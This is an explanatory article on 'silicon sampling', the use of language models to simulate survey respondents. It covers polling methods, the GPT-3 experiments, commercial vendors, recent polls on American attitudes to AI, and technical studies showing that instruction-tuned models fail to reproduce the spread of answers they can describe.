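# Using language models to simulate public opinion about AI

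## Asking a model instead of asking the public

Silicon sampling is the practice of having a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer survey questions as if it were many different people, and tallying the answers as in a poll. A researcher describes a person to the model (for example, a 61-year-old woman in Ohio who left school at 18 and votes Republican). The researcher then asks a survey question, records the answer, and repeats this with another description. Academics and market researchers have tried the method on subjects from presidential elections to soft drinks.

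A ministry drafting a law may want to know whether the public would support a licence for the most powerful AI models. A laboratory may want to know how far people trust its products, and a campaign may want to find a promise about AI that would win votes. Each could commission a survey and wait for the results, or ask a language model to play a thousand citizens and have a table of percentages the same afternoon. Few studies have tested whether, on questions about AI, those percentages resemble what a thousand real citizens would have answered.

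### What a poll does and why it has become expensive

A poll infers what a large population thinks from the answers of a small part of it. Pollsters traditionally draw that part at random from a list covering nearly everyone, such as all home addresses. Each person then has an equal or at least a known chance of selection, as Keeter explains in *Polling course overview*, and the result is called a probability sample. If *n* people answer and a share *p* of them says yes, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 1,000 people who split evenly, it is about 1.6 percentage points. Newspapers report twice that, roughly 3 points, as the margin of error. The margin barely depends on the size of the population, so 1,000 answers can be enough to estimate the views of 260 million American adults.

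Many people selected for a poll never answer, and those who do are not typical. For example, college graduates are more likely to take part. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting answers from under-represented groups more and answers from over-represented groups less. If graduates make up half of the respondents but a third of the population, each graduate's answer counts as two-thirds of an answer and everyone else's as four-thirds.

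Morris (2026), in *All polls are models now*, reweighted one pollster's interviews from before Wisconsin's August 2026 primary to match the people who usually vote in an August primary. The error on the margin between the candidates fell from about 24 points in the raw data to about 10. He concludes that every poll now rests partly on a statistical model, and that the old picture of polling as drawing marbles from a bag has been out of date for decades. Silicon sampling therefore cannot be faulted for replacing a pure measurement with a calculation, though a weighted poll still starts from answers that people gave.

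Those answers have become hard to get. In 1997, 36% of the households that Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tried to reach by telephone completed an interview, according to *Telephone Polling On The Decline* (2019). By 2018 the rate was 6%, and Pew's *Response rates in telephone surveys have resumed their decline* (2019) lists the surge in automated marketing calls among the likely causes. Standing panels, whose members agree in advance to take surveys, lose people both at recruitment and at each survey. In a poll of 1,165 American adults described in AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), the panel's recruitment rate was 24.9% and 29.7% of the members drawn for the survey completed it, giving a cumulative response rate of 7.4%.

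A low response rate does not necessarily make a poll inaccurate. Pew studied this four times between 1997 and 2016 and found little relationship between response rates and accuracy. Polls become biased when the decision to take part is related to what the poll measures, as in polls about volunteering, where standard weighting does not remove the bias. Low response also makes polling more expensive. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, who heads survey methods there, describes the work involved. Pew draws home addresses at random, writes letters to them, and lets people answer by telephone if they dislike the web. One survey provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*.

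Cheaper polls use opt-in samples of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for payment. Dimock (2026) writes in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that these polls are multiplying while the expensive kind becomes relatively scarce. Some respondents click through the questions just for the reward. Keeter reports that 12% of adults under 30 in a Pew opt-in sample said they were licensed to drive a nuclear submarine.

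In practice, the alternative to a silicon sample is often a cheap online panel rather than a careful random one, which weakens the argument that simulation saves money. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research makes this point in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). It also says that models are probably worst at simulating the populations that cost the most to reach.

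### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next one, *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁). The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. During training, developers adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The model at this stage is called a base model, and it continues any text in the manner the text suggests. It assigns different probabilities to the next token after "I am a retired miner and I think robots are" than after "I am a software engineer and I think robots are".

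Silicon sampling puts a description of a person, which researchers call a persona, before the question to shift the probabilities of the possible answers. The model picks its answer at random according to those probabilities, so the same persona can yield different answers on different runs, much as two people who fit the same description may disagree.

Today's chatbots have also gone through post-training, in which developers train the base model on instructions and on ratings of its answers until it behaves as an assistant. This can change the opinions the model expresses. Rothschild and colleagues note that developers tune public models to avoid controversial positions, which makes it harder for the models to imitate people who hold them. Every model also has a training cut-off, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Companies retrain and update their models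 without notice, so the same synthetic respondents (simulated people) may give different percentages in March and June.

### The experiments with GPT-3

Lisa Argyle and colleagues named silicon sampling in their 2023 paper *Out of One, Many*. They used GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020 that is now outdated. They were responding to the familiar complaint that language models reproduce the prejudices in their training text. They argued that a model contains many biases, both for and against the same groups, and that the right description of a person can elicit the biases common in that person's part of society.

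The method follows from a simple decomposition. Let *V* be a vote and *B* a backstory, meaning a person's age, race, party and so on. The overall share of a vote is then

*P*(*V*) = Σ *P*(*V* | *B*) · *P*(*B*), summed over all backstories.

By default, a model draws on a mix of backstories that reflects who writes on the internet. Argyle and colleagues replaced that mix with the backstories of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey with a nationally representative sample. The model then had to supply only *P*(*V* | *B*), the probability that a person with a given backstory votes a certain way. This method corrects the mix of people but not the model's errors about a group's views.

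The paper defined algorithmic fidelity as, in short, the degree to which a model reproduces the patterns of answers found in specific human groups. It proposed four criteria and deliberately set no numerical threshold for any of them:

1. People cannot tell the model's answers from human ones (a "social science Turing test").
2. People can infer from an answer what kind of person the prompt described (backward continuity).
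3. The answer follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content (forward continuity).
4. Ideas, demographics and behaviour hang together in the answers as they do in human data (pattern correspondence).

In the first of three studies, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans, each time in the persona of someone who had done the same task in an earlier survey. The team hired 2,873 people to judge the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The judges thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They also guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, both well above the 33% expected by chance. The whole study cost $29 in model fees.

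In the second study, which simulated votes, GPT-3's Republican share for 2012 was 39.1%, compared with 40.4% among the human respondents. The figures were 43.2% and 47.7% for 2016, and 47.2% and 41.2% for 2020. GPT-3's share was too low in the first two elections and too high in 2020, the only one held after its training data ended. The 2020 error was also the largest. The match looked better for individual people, with a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 between simulated and reported votes on a measure suited to yes-or-no data. In a third study, GPT-3 was given eleven of a person's survey answers and supplied the twelfth. The strength of association between pairs of survey items, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the human data by 0.026 on average.

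These results were striking for 2023, but the voting test was easy because the backstories included party and ideology, which together largely predict how an American votes. GPT-3 did poorly with pure independents, whose party gives no clue. Opinions on AI regulation may be similarly hard to predict, since party is a much weaker guide to them than to votes. Argyle and colleagues asked researchers to check the model's fidelity again for each new topic, and proposed the method mainly for trying out questions and hypotheses before studying people. Rothschild and colleagues judge the record since then to be mixed. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's own simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly.

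### Who sells and uses synthetic respondents

Investors are funding this approach while academics still disagree about it. Simile, a start-up in Palo Alto, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*. CVS Health, an American pharmacy company, used 400,000 of Simile's simulated consumers to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Deloitte is also a client. Simile claims an accuracy of 85 to 99%, based on its own figures.

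Its competitor Aaru, founded in 2024, assigns each simulated person an age, income, gender and postcode, and draws on data such as card purchases and food-delivery orders. Its clients include EY, Accenture, McDonald's and Bayer. Morris compares such products to Multivac, a computer in Isaac Asimov's fiction that interviews one citizen a year and infers everybody else's vote.

Aaru's co-founder Ned Koh responds to critics that people misreport themselves, so a simulation can come closer to the truth than a survey. In Roytburg (2026), *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients*, he cites a study for which EY surveyed 3,600 people in 30 countries, 82% of whom said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after the parents died. Koh puts the real figure at 20 to 30%, and Aaru's simulated respondents came out at roughly 40%. His argument has some force for behaviour but much less for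 an opinion about licensing AI models. No later purchase or renewal reveals what the person "really" thought about licensing, so a sincere answer to a well-made question is about the best evidence there is.

Political campaigns are a likely next market. In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab explains his rules for parties considering simulated focus groups. Under these rules, a party may use a simulated group to test a message if the decision is small and reversible. It should not use one to find out how people feel about a topic, which is what the ministry with its draft AI law wants to know. In the same programme, Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University worries about leaders who ask an AI what the public thinks and then present the answer to the public as the public's own opinion.

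Survey professionals are wary too. Rothschild and colleagues accept using synthetic respondents to find faults in a questionnaire before real people see it. They consider it riskier to fill gaps in human data with synthetic respondents, and riskiest to use samples with no humans. They avoid the phrase "synthetic samples" because, they say, the method is "not a sampling design".

### The model's own answer, a persona's answer and a forecast

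There are three easily confused ways to get something that looks like opinion out of a language model.

Someone can ask a chatbot whether governments should license powerful AI models. If the chatbot takes a side, the answer is the model's own. It comes from the training text and whatever the developer rewarded in post-training, and it doesn't represent any population. Asking a thousand times would show only how much the model's answer varies.

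In silicon sampling, researchers put a description of a persona before a survey question, have a language model answer it, and repeat this for a thousand personas. They then calculate the topline, which is the share of the whole sample that gives each answer. The usual margin of error is misleading here because it shrinks to about 0.3 points with 100,000 synthetic respondents, but adding respondents doesn't reduce errors in what the model has learned about how such people answer.

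A third approach is to ask the model directly what percentage of adults would say yes, which is a forecast. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) bases his discussion of the field on the difference between forecasting and measuring. Forecasters can use any method that works, and experts do predict elections from economic growth and presidential approval without talking to voters. Recht finds silicon sampling baffling but calls language models excellent at prediction, citing new work by Eva Vivalt in which they predicted the results of randomised trials with surprising accuracy. He thinks the academic disputes are about what simulated answers measure.

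The same model could decline to take a side when asked for its own view, produce personas of whom 80% want licences, and forecast that 65% of the public want them. An accurate forecast would not be evidence that the personas represent the public well. The model might also be recalling a published poll from its training data, which would be little help with a question nobody has yet put to the public.

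Some objections would remain even if simulations became more accurate. In Pew Research Center's interview, Kennedy says AI may in time imitate people's answers more closely, but she holds that the point of a poll is to give real people a voice by asking them. Her objection is stronger when the topic is AI, because the technology would be used to answer for the people who want a say over it.

### Why AI is an awkward subject for the method

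One difficulty is that training data about AI comes disproportionately from engineers, journalists, academics and companies with products to sell. A retired farm worker may have firm views on AI but have published none of them. Using real backstories puts the right number of retired farm workers in the sample, but the model must still guess their views from other people's writing about AI or from what farm workers have said about other subjects. It is also unclear whether these guesses will be too favorable or too hostile to AI, because the training data includes both product announcements and a century of stories about machines that turn on their makers.

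The other difficulty is that the model answering questions about AI is itself an AI. Models may have a pro-AI lean, a systematic tendency to rate AI more favourably than the relevant human or factual benchmark, and researchers have begun to test for one. The lean could come from the training text, or from post-training by companies that sell AI and have an interest in how governments regulate it, even if no one intended it. For example, a model that developers have trained to be an agreeable and useful assistant may also give answers that favour AI assistants when it responds as an electrician or a nurse. Such a lean would shift many personas' answers in the same direction, so weighting by age, party or education would not remove it.

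## What people say about AI, and how reliable that benchmark is

Researchers need human answers against which to judge a silicon sample of opinion about AI. Many surveys are available, mostly American, and they broadly show that more Americans are worried about AI than pleased with it, and that large majorities want somebody to control it. The exact percentages are a less reliable benchmark because they vary with the wording of the question, the answer options and how the pollster found respondents.

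### What the newest polls found

AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults from a probability panel on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Respondents could choose "too fast", "about right" or "too slow", and 27% chose "about right", according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

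Fear of catastrophe is common too. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

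Pew Research Center (2026) put a broader question to 3,488 adults in June, mostly online but with some telephone interviews. It asked how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Given three options, 52% said more concerned than excited, 9% said more excited than concerned, and 37% said equally both. The concerned share was 37% in 2021, according to Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. It rose to 52% in 2023 and has changed little since.

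Trust in the leaders of AI companies is low. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust in them at all, 29% had "not so much", and 3% had a lot. Support for regulation is high, with 86% in favor of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found a smaller majority when it asked about the government's record, with 65% saying it has done "too little" to regulate AI.

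Questions with such large majorities are a weak test of a simulation. A model that made every persona support safety standards would match 86% of the individual answers without identifying anyone who disagrees. A more revealing test would be whether the model can predict which people are in the other 14%.

Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* places the United States among the more pessimistic countries. Most Americans call AI's present effect on society mixed, but 35% call it negative and only 10% positive. But Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of the 37 countries it polled, as Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. A model that has learned mainly American attitudes would therefore probably get the direction of opinion wrong in much of the world.

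### Why these opinions are hard to reproduce

Many people have no settled view about AI. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Pew's Eileen Yam explains that her team often offers "not sure" as an answer on AI questions, and that on some of them a share in the high teens or low twenties chooses it. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June whether the United States or China was ahead in AI, 33% were not sure. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 53% said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI. A good silicon sample has to reproduce the share of people who are unsure on each question.

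Party predicts opinions about AI less well than it predicts votes. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among registered voters, 79% of Republicans and Republican leaners planned to back the Republican candidate for Congress in 2026, against 2% of Democrats and Democratic leaners, a gap of 77 points. When AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans answered "too fast", a gap of 22 points. That difference is not small, but most of a persona's answer still can't be predicted from its party.

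The gap between liberals and conservatives is also new, at least on whether AI might end humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. A model that had learned the 2023 pattern would show slightly more concern among conservatives, when concern is now 17 points higher among liberals. Other questions also show a divide. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious.

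The parties have also given their voters few cues about AI. Daniller and colleagues report that in Pew's July 2026 survey of 3,554 adults, 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy. When AP-NORC asked which party would do a better job of handling AI, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

People can also be enthusiastic and worried at once. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 British adults, in which 77% agreed with a statement about feeling enthusiastic about the benefits of AI chatbots and 70% agreed with a separate statement about feeling worried about their risks. These figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of the sample must have agreed with both. A simulation could match each percentage exactly and still misrepresent the people, for instance by having too few of them agree with both statements.

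Answers also depend on whether the question is about risk to society or to the respondent. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40.3% of Americans considered generative AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 23% said the same about the risk to themselves. A persona described only as worried about AI would not capture that difference.

Some measures of opinion about AI are changing faster than others. A Bentley University and Gallup survey, described in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, found that the share of American adults who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. Among adults under 30, it was nearly half. Pew's measure of concern rose by only two points between 2025 and 2026. Anyone comparing a simulation with last year's poll would therefore estimate its error differently depending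 on which question they used.

### Two wordings, two pictures

Pew's question about concern and excitement offers a middle answer, but Quinnipiac's September poll didn't offer one when it asked whether AI would do more good than harm or more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives.

| Answer | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 52% | 53% |
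| Middle | 37% | not offered |
| Positive | 9% | 34% |
| No opinion or no answer | about 2% | 13% |

Suppose the same 100 people had answered both questions. The negative group is almost the same size in each. The simplest explanation for the other differences is that, without a middle option, about 25 of the 37 people in Pew's middle group would give a positive answer, 11 would have no opinion and one would give a negative answer. One newspaper could then report that one American in eleven is positive about AI and another that one in three is, and both would be quoting their polls accurately. The missing middle option may not explain the whole gap, because one question is about how people feel about AI's spread and the other is about what they expect in their own lives.

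Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. Gallup's positive share was 9%, the same as Pew's. All five surveys still had more negative than positive answers. American opinion therefore seems to lean negative however the question is asked, but the size of that lean depends a good deal on the questionnaire. A silicon sample with 34% positive answers would match Quinnipiac's poll exactly but differ from Pew's by 25 points, so a fair test has to give the model the same question and answer options that people had.

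Some results are more stable. In February 2026 Pew asked about the pace of AI and offered "not sure" as an answer, which AP-NORC did not. According to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 63% answered "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". The 63% is within a point of AP-NORC's 64%. The people who chose "not sure" seem to have come almost entirely from the other two answers.

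Answers to questions about extinction are much more sensitive to wording. In November 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 43% were very or somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's figure three years later was 73%. Worry has grown since 2023, but 73% is also higher than the 61% that YouGov found among liberals in 2026. Part of the difference is probably due to wording, because it is easier to be concerned that something "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause" the end. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI, 41% were concerned (*Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*).

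### What more detailed data look like

A simulation can match a survey's overall result by luck if its errors for different groups cancel out. This is less likely with richer surveys, because the simulation also has to reproduce how answers to different questions are related.

The AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) asks Americans about AI systems that might have minds. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports on three waves, each with new respondents. The first surveyed 1,232 people in late 2021, and the second put the same questions to 1,169 people in April and May 2023. The third, in mid-2023, asked 1,099 people 111 mostly different questions. In 2023, one in five adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. About 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, 69%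 supported banning its development, and 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans. Few people had published their views on such questions in 2021, so the survey tests whether a model can do more than reproduce a familiar debate.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2023 supplement to relate support for regulation to trust and perceived risk. It separates soft measures, such as slowing development, from strong ones, such as bans. People who saw more risk or trusted the government more were more supportive of both. Those who trusted AI companies and AI systems were less supportive of restrictions. "Pattern correspondence", one of Argyle and colleagues' criteria, concerns relationships like these.

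In a newer study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) examine trade-offs with a conjoint experiment. In this kind of experiment, people choose between packages whose features vary at random, and researchers infer from their choices how much each feature matters. The study surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each proposal for regulating AI combined an objective (innovation or safety), an authority (government or companies) and a level (national or international), for eight possible packages. Respondents saw pairs of proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, chose one from each pair and rated both.

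The main statistic is the marginal mean, the probability that people choose a proposal with a given feature, averaged over the proposal's other features. It was 12 percentage points higher for safety than for innovation. Because people choose one proposal from each pair, that corresponds to roughly 56% against 44%. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. The public therefore leans towards safety but still often chooses proposals that promote innovation, so a simulation in which safety always won would badly exaggerate the preference.

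A single "global public" persona would hide differences between countries. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India and not statistically significant in China. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies. The Chinese preferred national rules, Americans had no clear preference, and the other five publics favoured international rules. Respondents with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs leaned less strongly towards safety than everyone else.

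The two studies disagree on whether people's views on restricting AI are linked to trust. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?", on a seven-point scale, and found no link between the answers and trust in government, trust in technology firms or political ideology. Bullock and colleagues did find links with trust. Both may be right, since the studies covered different countries and years, and wanting some regulation is not the same as wanting a ban. But a simulation that matched one study could fail against the other, and the researcher would have to justify which human data to believe.

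### How far to trust the human answers

Lundgren and Tallberg recruited respondents through Dynata, a survey company that filled quotas for age, gender and education in each country. Quotas make a sample resemble the population on those traits but don't control for others, such as familiarity with technology, which is a particular problem in research on AI.

Enock and Margetts recruited their British sample through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid studies, and matched it to the population by age, gender and region. In this sample, 92.7% had used a chatbot, compared with 40% in 2025 and 58% in 2026 in two other British surveys they cite. If 80% of chatbot users and 40% of non-users were enthusiastic about the benefits (figures invented for illustration), a sample with 92.7% users would show 77% enthusiasm, while a population with 58% users would show 63%. Their own figure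 of 77% may be too high by a similar amount, and a simulation that matched it would have reproduced the opinions of people who take online surveys rather than those of the British public.

Opt-in samples also include people who give bogus answers. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) suggests that the young adults who claimed a licence to drive a nuclear submarine were not unusual. It reports on a November 2024 survey that asked 11,114 opt-in respondents four trap questions whose true answer is almost always no. About 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, 6% said they used a social network that does not exist, and 18% answered yes to at least one of the four questions.

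Many of these respondents answer "yes" whatever the question, so their errors don't cancel out as random noise would. In the sample, 7% did so on at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions. In an earlier Pew comparison, the figure was 8% for opt-in samples and between 1% and 2% for probability panels. If 7% of a sample always answer yes, and 5% of everyone else truthfully do, the poll will show nearly 12%, so a rare experience with AI, such as having a chatbot as a romantic partner, would look more than twice as common as it is. On policy questions, the direction of the error depends on the wording, because the same people would say yes both to supporting a ban and to trusting AI companies.

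Inattentive respondents also favour answers near the top of the list. Across 13 questions in Mercer's survey, listing an answer first raised its share by 7 points on average, and by 11 points among those who gave their age as 18 to 29. Many bogus respondents probably lie about being young, so opt-in figures for young adults deserve particular suspicion, including any that suggest a large generational divide over AI. Removing everyone caught by the trap questions cut the average order effect to 3 points and nearly eliminated the habitual yes-sayers. But it also increased the poll's error on the 2024 presidential vote, because the bogus answers had offset a surplus of Democratic voters.

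Some survey respondents may now be AI programs. Mercer's team read the answers to an open question about what politicians should know about the respondent's situation, and classed 1% as probably written by AI. Some contained phrases such as "As an AI", and others were implausibly formal. Mercer notes that the team may have missed subtler ones, and the survey dates from 2024, when fewer programs could complete an online questionnaire unaided. Probability panels are largely protected because nobody can sign up for them. With an opt-in benchmark, a researcher could end up comparing a language model with a sample partly filled in by other language models, and a closer match would then be harder to interpret.

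## How a synthetic respondent is built and its answer read out

After choosing a human benchmark, a researcher still has to decide whom to describe to the model, how to word the question and how to turn the model's output into a percentage. Some of these choices change the result by much more than a poll's margin of error. Pew's question about AI in daily life is a convenient example because human responses from June 2026 are available: 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% were equally concerned and excited.

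### From a population table to a percentage

The procedure starts with a table of the population, usually from a census or a large survey, showing, for example, how many adults are over 65 or finished college. The researcher draws personas from this table. Argyle and colleagues copied theirs from real survey participants, which requires a record for each person. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, needed only the overall distribution of eight traits in the 2020 American National Election Studies, including race, age, party and church attendance. They drew each trait separately to make up 5,441 people. Across ten such samples, Joe Biden's share of the vote simulated with GPT-3.5 ranged from 56.6% to 58.0%. His share was 58.9% among the real respondents and 55.6% in a simulated sample that kept their actual combinations of traits.

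Drawing each trait separately produces some personas that match almost no real people, such as strong Republicans who call themselves extremely liberal. The resulting errors can evidently cancel out in the overall percentages, but they would distort a table of opinion about AI by party and ideology. Drawing whole rows from a survey file avoids this problem because each persona keeps a real person's combination of traits.

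Next comes the prompt. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, began theirs with a scene: it is 2020, and a researcher from a Singapore institute is visiting to ask what people value in life. They then described the persona in 14 facts, including home language, number of children, religion and parents' education, and gave an example of the answer format. A similar prompt for the AI question, written here for illustration, might be:

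> It is June 2026. A polling organisation has selected you at random for a survey. You are a 61-year-old woman in Ohio. You left school at 18 and vote Republican. Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited? Reply with one of these options only.

The date sets the scene but doesn't tell the model anything that happened after its training cut-off.

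A program then matches each reply to an option, and some replies match none. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), people and models rated short descriptions on a numbered scale. Base models gave unusable replies significantly more often than models trained to follow instructions, while fewer than 1% of people's replies were unusable. If a model gives unusable replies more often for some personas than for others, discarding those replies skews the sample, much as refusals can skew a poll.

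Finally, the researcher weights and counts. If persona *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, and *y*ᵢ is 1 when its answer is "more concerned" and 0 otherwise, the share of concerned respondents is

Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ.

All the weights are equal if the researcher drew the personas in the same proportions as the population.

### Three ways to read an answer

The simplest method is to have the model write one reply per persona and count the replies. A second is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. If the model assigns "more concerned" a probability of 0.8 in response to the Ohio prompt, then *y*ᵢ is 0.8 and the woman adds 0.8 to the count of concerned respondents. This removes the random variation that comes from sampling a single reply, but some companies reveal the probabilities of only the most likely tokens, and others reveal none. The model may also be about to begin with "My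 answer is", in which case the probabilities of the first token carry little information about the answer.

The third method is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each answer. The researcher can ask this about people like the Ohio woman, do the same for every other persona and average the results, or ask once about the whole adult population. The second version uses no personas, so it is a forecast rather than silicon sampling.

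*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight variants of these methods, using 32 million simulated answers from ten models that anyone can download. The questions came from American and German election studies and a Pew survey. Reading the first token's probabilities, a popular method since the GPT-3 experiments, did poorly. For the 2017 German election, switching to a method that forces the model to write one of the valid options raised the match with individual voters by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. On seven Pew questions about social change, which are more like the AI question, the gain was only 0.015 and could have been due to chance.

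To compare whole groups, the team used the total variation distance between two sets of percentages,

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|,

summed over the answer options. It equals the share of answers that would have to change to turn one result into the other. Asking for percentages for each persona reduced this distance by 0.22 for the 2017 German election and by 0.30 for the 2025 one, compared with first-token probabilities. For the American vote the reduction was 0.03, too small to rule out chance. Letting models reason before answering brought no consistent improvement.

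Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities at all, but that may be too strict for some models. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) numbered the answer options and found that two recent open models put more than 99% of their probability on those numbers. The models were therefore very unlikely to begin with words such as "My answer is" instead of a number.

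### Models that can describe a range of opinion but not produce it

Suppose someone asks a model how people like the Ohio woman would answer, and it replies that 55% would be more concerned, 10% more excited and 35% equally both. (All figures here are invented.) A silicon sample should reproduce that spread, so 1,000 calls in which the model answers as her should return about 550, 100 and 350 of the three answers, but they return 993, 1 and 6.

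Researchers rarely call the same persona 1,000 times, but the fault also affects a sample of 1,000 different personas. Suppose 70% of them resemble the Ohio woman, and for each of the other 30% the model assigns probabilities of 40% to concerned, 10% to excited and 50% to equally both. Drawing answers in those proportions would give a topline of 50.5% concerned, 10% excited and 39.5% equally both, close to Pew's result. If each persona always gives its likeliest answer, the topline is 70% concerned, 0% excited and 30% equally both, although the model gave "excited" a 10% probability in both groups.

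Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show that this happens in practice. When they told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. With the percentages swapped, it answered B in all 200. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52%. But when they asked for a list of 20 draws or a table of percentages in one reply, the result was within a total variation distance of 0.05 from the target in all five tests.

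They then tried 100 Pew questions, each with five ordered answers, using 100 personas described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The distance from the human results averaged 0.46. Asking GPT-4o once for the population's percentages, without personas, reduced it to 0.22. Copying the personas' traits from the people who had answered each question didn't help, and the distance was 0.48. In a separate check, the team put 100 combinations of persona and question to the model 50 times each. For 57 of them, the model gave the same answer every time.

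A distance of 0.22 means that more than a fifth of the answers were in the wrong place, so the forecast was not good, though it was better than the silicon sample. The Pew surveys dated from 2021 or earlier, and GPT-4o may have seen some of their results in training. But Jang and colleagues show that the forecast was more accurate than the personas even on the 25 questions where the forecast did worst, with a distance of 0.34 against 0.49.

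Post-training seems to be a large part of the cause. In three model families, the average distance from the explicit targets was 0.19 to 0.20 for the base models and 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 for the versions trained to follow instructions. For OLMo-2, a model whose developers published its intermediate versions, the distance grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44. Extra training without instruction training did not have this effect in Qwen2.5. The average distance for a version trained heavily on computer code was 0.17, slightly lower than for its base model. A likely explanation is that post-training rewards a single best answer, so a model does best by repeating that answer. Using base models instead is not an easy fix, because they also missed the more complicated targets and more often give replies that fit none of the options.

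An obvious fix is to raise the temperature, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities before the program draws a token. At temperature *T*, the odds between two options become

(*p*₁/*p*₂)^(1/*T*).

If the Ohio persona's probabilities are 99.3%, 0.1% and 0.6%, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 90%, 3% and 7%. A temperature of 11 would bring "more concerned" and "equally both" into the right proportion to each other, but it would also raise "more excited" to 25%, and no single temperature corrects all three. For the 70/30 target, GPT-4o would have needed a temperature near 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2. On a subset of the Pew questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the distance only from 0.479 to 0.463.

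Telling the model to reason did not work either. Jang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it was below 0.7. The numbers it wrote all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. Six other corrective prompts, including one that stated the problem explicitly, also left large errors.

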